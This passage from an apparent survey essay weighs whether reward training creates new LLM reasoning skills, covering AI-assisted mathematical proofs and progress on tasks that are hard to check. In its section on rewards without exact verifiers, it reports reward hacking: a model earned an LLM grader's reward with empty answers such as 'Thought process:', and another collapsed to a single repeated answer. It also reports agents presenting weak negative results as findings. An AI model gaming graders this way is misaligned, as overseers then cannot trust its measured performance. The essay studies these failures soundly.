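The best-known opposing result is ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, unusually long at the time, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models were given many attempts.

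In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled what an LLM knew beforehand by teaching it invented functions that each change a string of letters. They then used reward training on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised, and then longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate the same data produced none of these abilities. That may help explain why the small models of Zhao and colleagues, which learned letter operations by imitation, failed on new combinations.

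Yuan and colleagues report in a post about the work that training the model with rewards on single functions did not teach it to combine them. They think the discouraging pass@k results come mainly from tasks the base model could already do fairly well, where training can add little.

Other experiments find similar gains on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first appeared in the second. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters went from 58% to 78%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a number game in which a player might have to make 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, where one solution is (7 − 2) × (5 + 3). Reward training helped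 models handle longer lists of numbers and arrangements of brackets they had not seen, but they remained weak on deeply nested brackets such as 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)).

All these models were combining skills they already had. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested whether a model would discover a method it had never been shown. Some of the arithmetic problems gave a starting number and a list of operations. Others gave the result, and the model had to find the starting number. A model that had learned only to work forwards stalled at about 60% on longer problems, and one that had learned only to work backwards stalled at about 50%. A model that had seen both methods soon passed 95%, because reward training taught it when to use each. Working backwards would have earned the first model more reward, but it never discovered the method. The model was small and the runs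 lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the result is a reason for caution about short training rather than evidence of a general limit.

Simple arithmetic reconciles much of this. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will succeed on 12% of single tries and almost certainly at least once in 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that by improving at steps it can already do, a model can reach solutions that were previously out of reach. Whether that counts as sharpening old abilities or gaining a new one depends on whether one looks at the individual steps or the whole problem.

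A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still called the dispute unresolved. It suggested that reward training mostly improves selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. The later work by Chen and colleagues supports this, since it found gains and losses in the same training run. However, it used only models with 7 billion parameters, and leading companies train much larger ones for longer.

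### The unit distance problem

Testing a model on open mathematical problems avoids having to estimate what its base model could have done with enough luck. If nobody had solved a problem, its solution was not in the training data.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵟ once n is large enough.

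On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had no special training in mathematics and no harness to direct its search. The model found arrangements that exceed the conjectured limit for some fixed δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

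Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has size 1. For example, (3 + 4i)/5 has size 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². The model, whose reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look," replaced the Gaussian integers with these more complicated number systems, which can contain many more differences of size 1.

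Nine mathematicians checked the model's argument, found part of it "unnecessarily subtle", and wrote a simpler version. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the argument's ingredients to earlier work. Mathematicians had already built infinite sequences of suitable number fields and used them to design codes and pack spheres. The idea of using number fields against the conjecture was not entirely new either. They identify one novel ingredient, which is to let the complexity of the field grow without limit as the number of points grows.

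Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them can ever break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had found a case in which it does. According to Understanding AI, a specially chosen smooth force creates a shrinking vortex in which the fluid's speed grows without bound, although its energy stays finite.

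The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Levent Alpöge had solved three related, simpler problems after working with an LLM for about a month. Their draft papers ran to about 245 pages. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after hearing rumours of an Anthropic effort, and had then used the same broad approach, which "almost nobody" was working on. If he is right, the agents mainly completed a very difficult argument, and their result is weaker evidence that they can choose an unusual approach unprompted.

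On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. It got little attention because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### The idea credited to Claude

One way to state the Riemann hypothesis uses the von Mangoldt sum of length X, which adds the logarithm of p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10, it adds the logarithms of 2, 3, 2, 5, 7, 2 and 3, which come to about 7.8. The hypothesis implies that the sum never differs from X by much more than √X.

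In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that he chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him.

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the hypothesis. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. But the method uses derivatives to identify repeated zeros, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

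Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested applying a chain of √X lifts, each replacing one repetition. For a sum up to a million, the chain would have a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there had been tens of similar moments.

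He released the 17-million-line Lean proof without an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs, so an invalid step could survive only if every program had a bug that let it through. A person still has to confirm that the statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short.

### Patience, steering and understanding

One sceptical reading of these results is that the models search patiently through known techniques. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, quotes an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport defended this view of the unit distance result. Most people who worked on the conjecture believed it and tried to prove it, so few had looked hard for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, credited the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a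 wide knowledge of technical tools.

That describes the May result well. Anyone who used it to make predictions would have expected more successes on neglected problems that existing tools could settle, and failure on problems that need something new. The Riemann hypothesis belonged in the second group. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that experts prized it partly because they were fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone had to connect two separate areas. In October he still thought it needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a date.

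The reading can still be correct if "known techniques" includes new connections between them, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both already known. But patience would then explain very little, because 1,000 techniques can form 10³⁰ sequences of ten, too many for any computer to try. A search succeeds only if something directs it towards promising combinations, and people would call that insight in a human mathematician.

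Marcus also objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many attempts had failed. Google DeepMind did give such a figure that month, according to Quanta Magazine, reporting that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The success rate of about 2.5% fits persistent search better than reliable brilliance, though the nine proofs are still new.

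Some claims of novelty have been wrong, though. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used an LLM to solve an open Erdős problem. A few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Checking that such a result is new therefore requires searching the literature, which a proof checker can't do.

On a second reading, the credit belongs to the people who steer the models, so models should produce nothing important without an expert's guidance. Alpöge's account partly supports this, since he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The unit distance proof is evidence against it. According to Newport's email, mathematicians extracted the counterexample from a long transcript, but Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the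 presentation. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the proofs he gets from LLMs, yet he and Barreto share authorship with Tao and others on a significant result about sets of whole numbers. Their main contribution was to pick problems, have one chatbot check another's work, and word their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were.

The third reading, that a model can prove a theorem without understanding it, makes a less clear prediction. If understanding means having ideas that others can grasp and reuse, we would expect long proofs that teach people nothing. The unit distance proof doesn't fit that prediction, because people simplified it and applied related techniques elsewhere. The Riemann proof might fit. Understanding AI judged that it was too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help in other areas, while Alpöge expects others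 to simplify it massively. If understanding means an inner experience that makes no difference to the proofs, its absence doesn't predict which theorems a model can prove, and so sets no limit on reasoning.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon, whatever their view of AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved around 2035. Claude itself estimated the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

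### A "novelty horizon"

The same month brought a new argument that LLMs can't discover anything. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, hold that a task is beyond an LLM if it requires any of three things:

- going outside the convex hull of the training data, which is roughly the region between the examples;
- causal reasoning that is not contained in the correlations the model learned;
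- information from after its training.

The researchers tested this on a short circuit protected by diodes. An LLM, with and without a full description of the procedure, wrote programs to generate voltage and current measurements, which the researchers compared with real ones. The generated data were much too neat. In the real experiment, resistance differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. In the generated data, the difference was about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is just the computer's rounding error from doing the division. The program written with the full description also put every voltage in the wrong range.

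This is a good reason not to accept invented data as evidence, but a physicist who had to write down readings without touching the circuit would also have to invent them. A fairer test of discovery would let the model choose measurements, see the results and work out the law, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did with simpler systems.

The convex hull is also a poor boundary for novelty. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that when data have many dimensions, as images do, almost every new example lies outside the hull, including ordinary photographs that networks classify correctly. It is unclear whether Kimuya and colleagues would place the Riemann proof within or beyond their horizon. If it lies beyond, an LLM has crossed the horizon, though with a mathematician's help. Otherwise, the reasoning possible within the horizon includes a proof that mathematicians had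 failed to find for 167 years.

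## Whether the gains reach problems whose answers cannot be checked

Since the proofs of 2026, the sceptics' main concern has become that AI may be improving quickly only on problems whose answers a computer can check. The program Lean could check the Riemann proof, but no such program exists for a diagnosis, a legal strategy or a choice of research topic.

### A proof and a business plan

Reward training suits theorem proving well. If a model makes eight attempts to prove a theorem, the proof checker Lean can test all eight, and a wrong proof almost never passes. The training program can repeat this for a million theorems without anyone reading the proofs.

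If the model wrote eight business plans for a bakery, someone would have to open eight bakeries and wait several years to see which plan was best. Luck would also affect the results. Suppose a good plan succeeds 30% of the time and a mediocre one 20%. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 300 bakeries per plan. An experienced investor could grade all eight plans in an afternoon, but training on those grades would teach the model to write what the investor likes, which may differ from what makes money.

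Many tasks can be only partly checked. A program can test whether software gives the right output, but it can't easily test whether other engineers will be able to maintain the software. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only that a proof is valid. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof that starts where his own paper left off. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would try that approach or what else it could prove.

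The argument therefore predicts faster progress on tasks whose answers can be checked easily and exactly. It implies a hard limit only with the added assumption that either nobody can build a good enough check for other tasks or skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over to them.

### Marcus, Tao and Sutskever

OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might only make clever use of the proof checker Lean and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's design, its training or how often it failed.

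His complaint about disclosure is fair. But the claim of "no generality whatsoever" was already hard to reconcile with the unit distance result in May. That result came from a model that OpenAI describes as general-purpose, and people checked it by reading it.

In a July lecture, Terence Tao distinguished solving open problems from building theory, and warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces many true results that are not necessarily useful. Marcus, who discusses the lecture in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, saw no evidence that the newest models could build theory. A theory is good if its definitions and methods help other mathematicians for decades, and nobody knows how to turn that into an automatic reward.

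Ilya Sutskever, who expects AI to learn everything people can, shares part of the sceptics' worry. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared today's models to a student who does well at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who also does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. That could explain why a model with excellent scores may fix one bug by adding another, then bring back the first when told about the second.

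Sutskever also pointed out that people learn a great deal without an outside verifier. He thought they have an internal sense of how well they are doing, and that machines could have something similar. He therefore attributed the weakness to current training methods.

### A research paper in six days

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they are not claiming a hard limit. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run.

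In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of papers that two research teams had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, extra credits for experiments and full access to the web. The research teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

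The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after testing them on small hand-picked or artificial data sets, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, failed in nearly all the same ways.

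Some of these failures fit the argument about verifiers well, because no program could have checked during training whether the agents had adequately answered a research question. But the agents also broke strict limits on paper length, which a program can check instantly, so the lack of a verifier can't explain all the failures.

The agents also used AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So they had a program that could recognise bad research but failed to make good use of it. Such a program might still be useful for training them.

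The study covered only two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written them, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. It also can't show that the chasm is growing, which would require measurements at two times. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the study.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer another explanation for such uneven ability. They think training data lack a signal about brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their examples include metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), flexibility and lifelong learning. An agent that doesn't notice it has plenty of time left, or that its approach has failed, seems to lack metacognition and flexibility. On this view, developers could make ability less uneven by collecting different data, even without a better verifier.

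### What companies measure inside their own laboratories

OpenAI reports larger numbers for the work its researchers delegate to AI agents. *Research acceleration* estimates that, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

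Success varied widely by type of work. The table adds figures from two news reports on the same data, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Work handed to agents | Estimated success |
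|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents don't consistently do well on checkable work and badly on uncheckable work. Their results are in almost the reverse of the order we would expect if only ease of checking mattered, which would put code near the top and communication near the bottom. Engineers can run code to see whether it works, but no program can check whether a message explains a result well. Agents may do better at communication because a message has many acceptable versions, while a single mistake can make a change to a large software system fail. The tasks may also differ in difficulty.

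OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved a test. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, one of them credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. These are anecdotes from a few people, and colleagues who worked on later training and safety still credited people with every main idea. But choosing ideas is among the most open-ended parts of research, and the agents had started to contribute to it in the first stage of training.

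In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks mislead. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing the benchmark estimates by ten, they are still three to four times as long as Naam's.

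Naam blames much of the gap on automatic scoring, which favours tasks with clear-cut answers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR, the nonprofit evaluator behind the best-known of these benchmarks, as acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to reduce "task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the gap is growing, although one side of the comparison is an extrapolation.

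Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They based their estimate partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes them as saying that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

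The estimate is for "well-specified" tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify and so might exaggerate the real improvement. METR was even less certain about broader tasks, according to the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate therefore shows rapid gains on tasks that are easy to check, but not how fast systems are improving on tasks that are hard to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

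### Checkable questions that models still get wrong

Models can get questions wrong even when the answers are definite. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The first in each group had to be one that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries.

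The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they reached 100%. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the related variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time.

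Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception questions, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in vision, using 2,876 short questions that ordinary people can answer. LeCun could cite both tests to support his view that the physical world is harder to learn than text.

These results are evidence against assuming that models can solve any problem whose answer can be checked. A program can check a count of mugs in a picture as easily as it can check a sum, and developers could generate millions of such pictures for reward training. The models fail either because they haven't been trained enough on such pictures or because the way they process images loses the detail. With text, they usually have the ability but don't use it reliably. An employer would care about that as much as about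 whether models can handle open-ended problems, since a worker who is wrong on a random 3% of easy questions needs supervision.

### Rewards without an exact verifier

Optimists reply that checking is often easier than solving, even without an exact verifier. It takes a while to find the factors of 2,021,027, but only a minute to confirm that 1,009 × 2,003 equals that number. Similarly, a reviewer can see that a data set is too small without knowing where to find a better one. If models can judge work that they can't yet produce, their judgements can serve as rewards.

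DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it trained a model to give proofs the same marks as human experts. That grader could earn its reward by guessing the right mark and inventing faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check that the faults were real. It then rewarded a proof-writing model for high marks and for judging its own work accurately. With many attempts and rounds of checking, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. So this kind of progress doesn't require an exact verifier, although mathematicians agree about what makes a proof correct far more than investors agree about business plans.

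For less exact subjects, developers use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. A rubric for a question about chest pain might require the answer to recommend emergency care and ask about other symptoms. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model this way, using another LLM to decide which criteria each answer met. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model did up to about 30% better than one trained on a single overall rating. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, which doctors wrote and an LLM applies, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that kind of grader.

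When problems are hard, even a grader with a small error rate can reward mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, and the grader accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are then wrong. If the model finds a trick that the grader always accepts, training will favour the trick over genuine attempts, which succeed only sometimes.

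Yulai Zhao and colleagues saw this happen in 2025. They were using an LLM to grade a model's answers against reference answers, and the model stopped solving the problems. It wrote only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", which the grader often marked as correct. The grader sometimes accepted even a single colon. The researchers made it much more resistant by training it on 20,000 examples of such empty answers, but this kind of fix covers only tricks that someone has noticed.

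In another 2025 experiment, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained a model without a grader, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often to each question. At first, the model improved at mathematics about as much as it did when rewarded for matching the true answers. After longer training, its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same answer to every question, which always matched the majority and so earned the reward.

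Models might still get better at problems whose answers cannot be checked if skills carry over from checkable tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little on other tasks. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it with rewards also improved its results in other subjects, whereas training it to imitate written solutions often made those results worse. This is evidence that skills can carry over, but many of the other tests also had definite answers, so it is weaker evidence about research or business.

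Better evidence comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. The tasks include legal briefs and nursing care plans, which no program can mark exactly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 matched or beat the expert 39% of the time, and that GPT-5.2 did so 71% of the time that December. Each task came with a clear brief, which made it easier than deciding what to work on, but progress on work that only people could judge was not slow.

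### What to expect in 2027

Suppose first that this kind of training cannot teach agents to do open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with better models. In those tests, agents in 2027 would do the engineering faster but still score 1 or 2 out of 6, even after companies had trained them on reviewers' criticisms. OpenAI's success rates would level off once agents had mastered the clear-cut tasks.

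If progress is only slower on problems whose answers cannot be checked, scores on the same test should rise, but later and less steadily than scores in mathematics. A few papers would come close to acceptance during 2027. OpenAI's agents would complete more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and researchers in more parts of the company would credit the agents with main ideas.

If the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks came from a shortage of measurement, different tests would disagree about it. Blind reviewers might give agents' papers much better marks than the original authors do, or the gap might shrink once someone measured checkable and open-ended tasks of equal difficulty. Human judgement is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted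 papers would have been rejected in a second round. Mineault and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly cover abilities that AI has already mastered.

The evidence so far suggests that gains reach problems without checkable answers more slowly, rather than not at all. Models improved quickly on GDPval without an exact verifier, and OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success on longer tasks in seven months, though an easier mix of tasks may account for some of that. Nobody can say how large the difference in speed is because measurement is poor, but poor measurement doesn't explain the two rejected papers, which both AI reviewers and human experts found inadequate. The case for a hard limit is strongest for decisions whose results take decades to appear and on which experts disagree in the meantime. Such decisions provide little information for reward training or grading, and people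 get very little useful feedback on them either.
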